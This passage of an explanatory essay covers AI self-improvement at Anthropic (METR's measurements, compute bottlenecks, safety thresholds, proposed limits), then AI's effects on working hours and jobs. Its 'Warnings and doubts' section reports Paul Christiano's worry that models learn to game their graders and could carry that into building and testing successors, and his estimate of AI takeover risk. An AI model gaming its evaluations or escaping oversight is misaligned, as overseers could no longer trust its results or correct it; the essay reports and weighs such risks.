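That range covers every row of the table. At $r = 0.4$ the doublings would take 12, 34 and 96 months, and at $r = 3.6$ they would take about 12, 7 and 4. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research, and $r$ could change once machines do it. The historical evidence makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it can't show that one will happen or that one has begun.

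### Chips and experiments

The most common objection to the model is that researchers have to test their ideas by training AI systems, which takes chips. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting.

If the model treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, the rate of research is proportional to the square root of each. If the number of chips stays fixed and AI supplies only the labour, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1/2}$ times as long as the last. Progress then speeds up only if $r$ exceeds 2. With Davidson's central estimate of 1.2, the doublings take 12, 15 and 19 months, so progress slows and there is no intelligence explosion.

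Supporters of the explosion argument reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, the same chips can run six times as many experiments on models of a given ability. If that were true of every experiment, the original model of the explosion would apply again. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers also need to experiment on models close in size to the best current ones, and those experiments don't need less computing power as the best models improve.

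In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. Labour could easily do so in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The answer depends on which version's assumptions are right, and that remains unsettled.

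Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. This supports the explosion argument, because it suggests that ideas have mattered more than the size of the training run. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can need enormous numbers of chips to find an algorithm that then trains a model with relatively little computing power.

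### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI has started improving itself comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

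The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI maintains. Such an index solves a practical problem, which is that benchmarks go out of date as models reach full marks. In the method that Ho and colleagues describe, each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and the model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

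where $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores together puts old and new models on one scale, even if they never took the same test. Ability on this scale rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort behind a model, so steady exponential progress appears as a straight line and faster progress as a steeper one.

METR found that since October 2025 the line had been 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That pace equals nearly two years of Anthropic's earlier progress per year. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to analyse the data. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's method, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure. The data may understate how fast Anthropic progressed earlier,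 which would make the acceleration smaller than it seems. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

The finding also depends on models that the public can't use. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real and extremely dangerous, but he concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could also fit a single jump, when Anthropic built Mythos, with no other change of pace. Only the unreleased models rule out this explanation.

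AI is not necessarily the cause of faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. But METR thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One candidate is the invention of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models. People came up with these models, and such an invention can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

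Readers also have to take much of the case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, since a rival would find a recipe for faster research very valuable, but a company that just wanted to control the story could give the same one. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. METR was more guarded, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

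Revenue is another common measure of acceleration, but it is easy to misread. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even though neither company was growing faster than before.

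METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and moderate evidence that AI is now the main reason. It covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, where AI is likely to improve fastest.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. What a model can do depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If the growth in computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. Suppose they used to supply a share $f$ of the growth. For overall progress to go $g$ times as fast, progress in algorithms must go

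$$a = 1 + \frac{g-1}{f}$$

times as fast. When $g$ is 2, that makes $a$ equal to 3 if algorithms supplied half of the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds, which matches Cotra's own figures. She then allows for experiments in the same way as the square-root model above, so researchers have to work about $a^2$ times as fast. Using a range of 2 to 3 for $a$, she gets a speed-up of four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her guess to about ten.

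She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally give a similar figure, saying that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Self-reports like these deserve suspicion. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools are far better now, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

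Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on its starting figure. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of only about three times, before any allowance for harder ideas. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. His estimate is consistent with a speed-up of either about three times or ten.

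Cotra writes in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data to a slightly slower timeline, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

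But METR has seen the line get steeper only once, which could be the start of an explosion or the effect of a single large improvement in research tools. Cotra's own reasoning shows why the second is possible. As ideas get harder to find, AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to keep progress at its new pace, so the line would flatten again if the loop were too weak. If $r$ is above 1 and chips aren't holding research back, the line should get noticeably steeper again during 2027.

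### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI is dramatically speeding up the company's research. The threshold applies if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in its pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress, at the baseline pace, in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the change.

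When Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October, it said that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. A week later it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on anything it had seen current models do. Under the policy, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to that.

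It makes sense to count expectations because a steeper trend shows up in test scores only after the research that caused it is over, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had already missed one significant acceleration until after it happened.

Outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic's filing doesn't name the future models the company is counting on or give a size or date for the acceleration. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. But a false statement in a document for a share sale could be expensive, so the claim is stronger evidence than a podcast remark, though much weaker than a measurement.

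Some evaluators think Anthropic could have gone further. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Based on the figures up to October, Cotra thinks the company has now crossed it by observation too.

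AI is contributing heavily to its own improvement, at least at Anthropic, but people still run the research. Altman's July remark is partly right if he meant that AI had begun to speed up AI research, but wrong if he meant that AI had taken it over. Change has not become too fast to predict, although forecasters have started to get it wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

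### Limits on self-improvement

By December, Altman was asking for limits on "how fast and how far" self-improvement may go. In the podcast passage that Sanders quotes, he said such limits seemed more important to him than letting everyone use new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research. That is a change of priorities for someone who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He doesn't think the limits have to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

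The simple model gives a reason to agree on limits early. If $r$ were 2 and the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take about 16 days. Nobody could properly test an AI model in that time, let alone negotiate a treaty about it. If $r$ were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, and the limits would have little downside. Since nobody knows $r$, it makes sense to prepare for the case in which delaying the limits is dangerous.

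A limit needs something to measure. Computing power is the traditional choice, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that line. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss instead. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss is its average surprise at the piece that actually comes next:

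$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. The related figure $e^L$ is called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces. Pachocki suggests that each company adopt common limits on measures like this, and cross one only when its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached an agreed milestone.

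A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss to computing power as a measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve science problems and write code. A company could stop at the limit and still make its model more capable in the second stage. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss figures in response to Pachocki's, agrees with the aim and writes that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

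On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had also acted on its own, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This keeps stronger models away from criminals, but it doesn't in itself slow the self-improvement loop, which runs on models inside the company. The pause could even widen the gap between what the laboratories have and what everyone else knows about.

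### Warnings and doubts

Some researchers think limits may come too late. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Self-improvement makes this worse, because a model that has learned to please its graders instead of doing the job would help build and test its successor, and its results might look excellent. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he and others had expected, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

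Neither man runs an AI company, so their warnings are hard to dismiss as marketing. Their expertise is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a three-year forecast depends on how strong the self-improvement loop is, and experts disagree about that.

Sanders reports that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, citing limited computing power, limited energy and the complexity of the real world. Energy mainly limits how many chips can be added, so it matters less if AI improves itself through better algorithms. The complexity of the real world is a stronger objection, because nobody can score how well an AI runs a company or treats a patient as quickly and reliably as they can score a benchmark. AI could therefore be improving itself and still become ever more uneven in what it can do.

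Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt new technology slowly applies less to AI laboratories. A laboratory builds the tool itself, employs people who know how to use it and can try it immediately without anyone's permission. Slow adoption elsewhere might delay the economic effects by decades without delaying the research much. A company whose self-improvement loop ran faster than its rivals' could pull ahead before most people noticed.

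Measurement may become the hardest problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. If the trend steepens again in 2027, evaluators will need harder tests and access to unreleased models to detect it.

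## Whether superintelligence will shorten the working week

Sam Altman predicted that superintelligence would leave people with plenty of work to do in the same July interview where he said that we are in the singularity (Ti Morse, *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup*, Relentless podcast, 2026). He said that technology had long promised people more leisure and that things had "gone in that direction", but that the "four-hour workweek" had never arrived for most people. He did not think AI would bring it.

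Many reports misquoted Sam Altman's reference to four hours as four days. The headlines of Hola's *Sam Altman has bad news for anyone hoping AI will lead to…* (2026) and TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?* both said he had ruled out a four-day week, but both articles quote him on a four-hour week. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026) referred to "four-hour days". Tangermann's headline made the strongest claim, that AI would "never" lead to a shorter week.

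A four-hour week is a tenth of the standard 40-hour American week, while a four-day week of 32 hours is four fifths of it. Someone could doubt that most people will ever work only four hours a week and still expect them to work 32. Altman may just have been using a stock phrase for a life of leisure, since Tim Ferriss published a bestseller called *The 4-Hour Workweek* in 2007.

### Altman's argument

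Altman's reasoning, pieced together from the fuller quotations, goes roughly like this:

1. AI will let people produce more in an hour.
2. When people can produce more, they want more.
3. They judge how they are doing by comparing themselves with others, which he calls "a relative game".
4. So they will mostly use the gain to get ahead, or to avoid falling behind, and will keep working long hours.
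5. They will complain about this, but "secretly" they will be happy, because they like being useful to each other.

He illustrated the last point with cooking, which he thinks people will still value doing for each other long after robots can do it well. He expects everyone to be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be". Taken literally, this compares the future with what people had expected, so working hours could still be somewhat shorter than today's.

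The third and fifth steps are in tension. Competition isn't needed to explain long hours if people are happy to be busy, and if it keeps them at work, they may all be working more than they would like. Altman could reply that people have both motives, and many do. But as TechSpot objected, he seems to assume that everyone has a satisfying, creative career, and it is hard to imagine people in monotonous jobs turning down shorter hours for the same pay.

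Enjoying a job may not protect it from automation either. The economist Joshua Gans, in *But I Like Doing This!*, models jobs in which people spend unpaid time on the tasks they like. An employer can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop workers from spending longer on the pleasant ones, which gives the employer an extra reason to automate those tasks. The model is pure theory, but it suggests that AI could take over the parts of a job that workers enjoy.

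### Rival predictions

Elon Musk, by contrast, predicted at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, like playing sports or video games. He assumes that AI and robots will produce nearly everything people need. Someone who cooks for friends because they enjoy it would fit both Altman's and Musk's predictions, since they are busy with work they chose. The two men disagree about whether people will still need to earn money. Progress in AI cannot settle that, because it depends on how a society shares out what the machines produce.

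Jensen Huang's view is closer to Altman's. *Sam Altman about the 4 day week*, an online post that collects such predictions, reports that Huang has said a four-day week is "probably" coming but that AI will make people who still have work busier than ever. The two predictions are compatible, because four ten-hour days add up to the same 40 hours as five eight-hour days. The post also reports that Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, expects a week of three and a half days, and that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has raised the possibility of two or three.

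### What a 32-hour week would take

Output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour. If output per hour rises by a fraction $g$, people can produce what they used to make in 40 hours in

$$H = \frac{40}{1+g}$$

hours. A gain of 25% therefore allows a 32-hour week with no loss of output, or 25% more output from the same 40 hours. People can also split the gain, for instance by working 36 hours and producing 12.5% more.

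The policy paper OpenAI published in April 2026 asks for the first of these. It suggests that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour, four-day week with no loss in pay, provided output and service levels stay constant, according to NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*. Employers would then turn the hours saved into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers can save up, or both. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, compared the plan with Dimon's ideas. OpenAI proposed these trials three months before headlines portrayed Altman as rejecting a four-day week. The proposal was not binding, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

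On 8 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, reintroduced a bill to shorten the working week, which Takano had first proposed in 2021. According to *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2026), it would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32. Someone who earns $30 an hour now gets $1,200 for 40 hours. With time and a half after 32 hours, the same week would cost the employer $1,320. The sponsors also promise no loss in pay, and paying $1,200 for 32 hours means raising the hourly wage by 25%, to $37.50. The employer's labour cost per unit of output would then stay level only if each hour also produced 25% more.

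Fortune's *Here's how Bernie Sanders wants to give you a 32-hour workweek* (2024) reported that critics of the 2024 version of the bill said it would force many companies to hire more people or lose productivity. They are right about some jobs. AI may help a programmer finish a week's work in four days, but a bus needs a driver for every hour it runs. The bill also covers only "nonexempt" employees, who are legally entitled to overtime. Many managers and salaried professionals are exempt, so the bill would miss many of the office workers whose jobs AI is most likely to speed up.

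Productivity is not yet rising fast enough to allow a 32-hour week soon without reducing output. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent…*, that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, close to the average since the Second World War. At that rate, if workers took all the gains as free time, a 40-hour week would shrink by 49 minutes in the first year and reach 32 hours in about 11 years.

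The economist Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly the newest "general purpose technology", like electricity or the computer. Earlier ones made productivity grow faster, but he leaves open whether AI will do the same, how large and lasting the effect would be, and who would benefit. Who benefits matters most for working hours, because people can afford to work less only if some of the gain reaches them.

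### Why competition might keep hours long

Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, can each choose to work 32 or 40 hours a week. Each starts with 2 points of wellbeing. A shorter week adds 1 point, because the free day is worth more to them than what the extra pay would buy. Earning more than the other adds 2 points, and earning less subtracts 2.

| | Ben works 32 hours | Ben works 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
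| Ana works 32 hours | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| Ana works 40 hours | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gets one more point by working 40 hours, and the same is true for Ben. So they both work 40 hours and get 2 points each, although they would each get 3 if they both worked 32. Neither can reach 3 by cutting their hours alone, because whoever cuts first drops to 1.

Altman treats the "relative game" as a reason to expect long hours. In this example it is also a reason to shorten them, since a rule that kept both Ana and Ben to 32 hours would make both better off. If Altman is right about status, his point is one of the better arguments for the legal limit Senator Sanders supports.

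The conclusion changes if people prefer being busy. If the free day took away a point instead of adding one, Ana and Ben would each get only 1 point by both working 32 hours, and they would be right to ignore anyone who wanted to limit their hours. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would want the extra day off if everyone else had it too.

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the smaller income that put them ahead. Far fewer preferred a shorter holiday that was still longer than other people's. The answers were hypothetical and came from people at one university, but they fit the example, in which people compete over income and enjoy time off for its own sake.

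The Sanders and Takano bill is poorly suited to this problem. Its time-and-a-half pay would make the extra eight hours more attractive to Ben, so it would shorten his week only if his employer refused to pay for them. A firm limit on hours or more public holidays would work more directly. A national rule also can't bind companies' foreign competitors.

### Keynes and the long fall in working hours

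The economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous forecast about working hours in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that within a hundred years people in rich countries would be four to eight times as well off and work about 15 hours a week. With four years to go, incomes have risen as much as he predicted, at least in the United States, but people still work far more than 15 hours a week.

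Keynes saw the difficulty Altman points to. He distinguished needs people feel regardless of what others have from needs they satisfy only by feeling superior to others, and wrote that the second kind may have no limit. But he expected the first kind to matter more. Altman's second and third steps are a reasonable explanation of why Keynes was wrong.

But working hours have fallen a great deal over the longer run. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimated that a full-time American worker in 1870 worked about 3,100 hours a year, or 60 hours a week with no holidays. The average is now about 1,800. In Germany it fell from about 3,300 to about 1,350. *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives similar figures, with workers averaging more than 70 hours a week in the early 19th century and full-time workers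 almost 43 in 2024. Those figures come from an advocate, but nobody seriously disputes that hours have fallen.

This history allows a rough test of Altman's prediction. American hours fell by about 0.35% a year after 1870 while output per hour grew by about 2%, so people took around a sixth of the gain as free time and the rest as income. If they keep doing so, and output per hour rises to $A$ times today's level, a 40-hour week becomes roughly

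$$H = 40 \times A^{-1/6}.$$

The table compares this with what would happen if people took the whole gain as free time and kept today's standard of living.

| Output per hour, compared with today | Weekly hours if people split the gain as they have since 1870 | Weekly hours if they take all of it as free time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 38.5 | 32 |
| 3.8 times | 32 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 27 | 4 |
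| 360 times | 15 | 7 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times | 4 | less than a second |

If people respond to rising productivity as they have in the past, Altman is right about the four-hour week, which would require output per hour to rise a millionfold. A four-day week would require less than a fourfold rise. That would take more than 60 years at the current rate of growth, but a superintelligence could presumably achieve it much sooner, so past behaviour is evidence against the headlines.

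The formula is crude, and it predicts a larger fall in American working hours since 1979 than has occurred. Takano's office puts the rise in US productivity over that period at 93.2%, enough for a worker to produce the output of a 40-hour week in 1979 in about 21 hours. The formula predicts that a gain of that size would reduce working hours by around 10%, but yearly hours have barely fallen.

The reason may be that people love being busy, but it may also be pay. Takano's office says that wages rose by only 33.7% over the same period, and workers can't afford much more time off if they don't get much richer. The senator's office said on the same day that wages are lower than they were 53 years ago. Both claims are unlikely to be true of the same measure of wages, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

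Explanations based on human nature have trouble accounting for differences in working hours between countries. Germans presumably compare themselves with their neighbours as much as Americans do, yet they work about a quarter fewer hours a year. More of them work part-time, and laws and union agreements give them longer holidays. Americans also got their 40-hour week partly through law. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set the standard at 44 hours and lowered it to 40 two years later. Hours had already fallen a long way by then, so the law was only part of the cause, but it is an example of people agreeing to limit how much they compete by working longer.

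### Four-day-week trials

Trials of the four-day week test whether companies can shorten hours without losing output. In the largest study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. The organisations spent several weeks reorganising work and dropping unnecessary meetings, then cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. Employees reported less burnout, better health and more job satisfaction. A comparison group of 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours reported no such improvement.

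The comparison group makes this study better than a simple before-and-after survey, but the companies volunteered instead of being assigned at random, and managers who expect a shorter week to go badly don't volunteer. The employees also rated their own wellbeing, knowing that a good result might let them keep the extra day off. The study is decent evidence that a shorter week makes people feel better at companies that choose it, but much weaker evidence about a hospital or factory that the law would force to adopt it.

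Evidence on output is weaker still. TechSpot cites an international study in which company revenue rose by 8% during four-day weeks, but revenue often rises over time anyway, if only because of inflation. It also cites a 40% rise in productivity at Microsoft Japan, which closed its offices on Fridays for one month in 2019. The company also limited most meetings to half an hour that month, so nobody can tell how much the free Fridays contributed.

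Supporters have interests in this debate too. 4 Day Week Global, which ran many of the trials, endorsed Senator Sanders's bill for a 32-hour week in 2024, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Enact a 32 Hour Workweek*. The organisation's chief executive said that growing evidence "firmly supports" the benefits for business, which overstates the strength of that evidence.

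The result most relevant to Altman's argument is that people with a free day generally liked it and did not look for more work to feel happy. But six months is short, and status competition might take longer to return.

### What AI has done to hours so far

Official figures show no sign yet that AI has shortened the working week. Private-sector employees in the United States, including part-timers, averaged a little over 34 hours a week at the end of 2025, almost the same as when ChatGPT came out three years earlier. Changes in hours can cancel each other out in a national average, so researchers have looked at particular workers.

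*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the study most favourable to Altman's prediction. It uses time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which more than 120,000 Americans recorded what they had done the day before. It compares jobs that generative AI could help with a lot with jobs that it could help with less, before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, working time rose by 0.075 hours a week for each percentile of exposure to AI, a difference of 3.75 hours a week between jobs at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Leisure fell by about as much.

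Their explanation is that employers want more of someone's work when each hour of it becomes more valuable, just as more efficient steam engines increased demand for coal in the 19th century. This doesn't depend on status competition. Over the whole period, hours rose most in jobs where AI complemented people's work, and pay was higher in those jobs too.

However, the estimate for 2023 is suspiciously large. Exposure means that AI could help with a job, not that anyone used it. If ChatGPT had a third more users among workers in the more exposed job, and only users changed their hours, each user would have to work more than 11 extra hours a week to produce the average increase. Some people might have worked longer because rivals were using AI, but an effect that large within a year is hard to believe.

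The design can show cause and effect only if hours in the two kinds of job would otherwise have moved in parallel. This part of the study covers one year before ChatGPT and one after, which is too short a period to check that. Offices were also still adjusting after the pandemic, which could have changed the same workers' hours. The longer comparison gives a smaller figure of 1.15 hours a week when it compares each occupation with itself over time. But the AI in those years included handwriting recognition and automatic text completion, which are poor guides to the effects of superintelligence.

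Some of the other results count against the idea that people work longer because they love it. Hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power, and job satisfaction fell as work-life balance got worse. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours rose more in remote jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring. If people worked longer because they loved it, the increase would not depend on weak bargaining power or monitoring.

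From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees, observing work two days a week and conducting about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Heise's *Study: AI does not make work easier, but more intense*, citing interim results in the Harvard Business Review, reported that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended their hours, often without being asked.

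That resembles Altman's prediction, except that the researchers warned of fatigue, poor decisions and burnout. The study shows how AI might lengthen the day, for example by making it easy to start one more task. But it can't show that AI caused the longer hours, because it didn't compare the company with a similar one that lacked the tools. Employees of a technology company may also be unusually keen to experiment.

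In South Korea, workers seem to have kept the time they saved for themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), which surveyed a representative sample of workers for the Bank of Korea, found that 51.8% used generative AI for work and that it reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But workers who saved more time hardly produced more, and mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. The survey relies on workers' own estimates of the time they saved, so it is weak evidence about cause. If the results are right, though, these workers were less busy than their employers thought, and AI slightly reduced the time they spent working each week, though official statistics would not show it.

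The Danish study in The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages* found little effect on hours either way.

Keen or overworked people may be more likely to use AI, and only a randomised experiment can largely rule this out as an explanation for differences in working time. In one such experiment, researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms would get an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. After three months, the workers who used it spent two hours less a week on email and less time working outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or kind of tasks they did.

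This is the best evidence that an AI tool can save people time without filling it with new work, at least for a few months. But it doesn't settle the argument with Altman, because only some workers in the experiment had the tool. His prediction is about a world where everyone has it, and where a person who finishes early may be competing with a colleague who stays. An employee who saves two hours on email still has the same contract, and it usually takes an employer, a union or a law to turn those hours into a shorter week.

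## Whether superintelligence is taking jobs

An employer who saves hours of work with AI can also choose to employ fewer people. Some company leaders predict this will happen on a huge scale, while others call the fear nonsense. Part of their disagreement is over meaning, because "AI is taking jobs" can mean at least four things.

Suppose a firm has 100 accountants and AI takes over a tenth of their work, such as matching invoices to payments. AI has automated a task, but all 100 may stay and spend more time on something else. If the firm dismisses ten, it has cut jobs. If it waits for ten to leave and doesn't replace them, nobody loses a job, but ten people it would have hired have to look elsewhere. Total employment falls only if the people the firm dismissed or never hired don't find other work.

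### From tasks to jobs

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that AI is eliminating tasks, not jobs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*). According to Barchart, he thinks companies may want more software engineers when each one can produce more. Whether this happens in a particular job depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper.

Suppose AI does a share $a$ of the work almost for free, and competition forces firms to cut their prices by the same share. Economists measure the response of buyers by the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, halving the price doubles sales. The number of workers the industry needs then changes by a factor of

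$$(1-a)^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If AI does half of the work, the industry needs 29% fewer people when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and 41% more when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. If firms keep the saving as profit instead of cutting prices, sales don't grow and employment is lower than these figures imply.

The assumption that AI costs almost nothing is realistic for some firms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of business spending, found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI. The paper warns that this does not show AI will reduce total employment, because demand for other workers could grow faster.

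Dario Amodei made an argument like Huang's in May 2026. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will all do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much of the work. They might want that much more software, but most people need only one tax return a year.

### The leaders' forecasts and their deadlines

Amodei was much gloomier a year earlier. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he has gone back and forth since then. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", in May he made the more hopeful argument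 about the remaining 10%, and in June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

Mustafa Suleyman gave the shortest timeline. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered on 13 February, he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks. He said most of the work that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do on computers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*).

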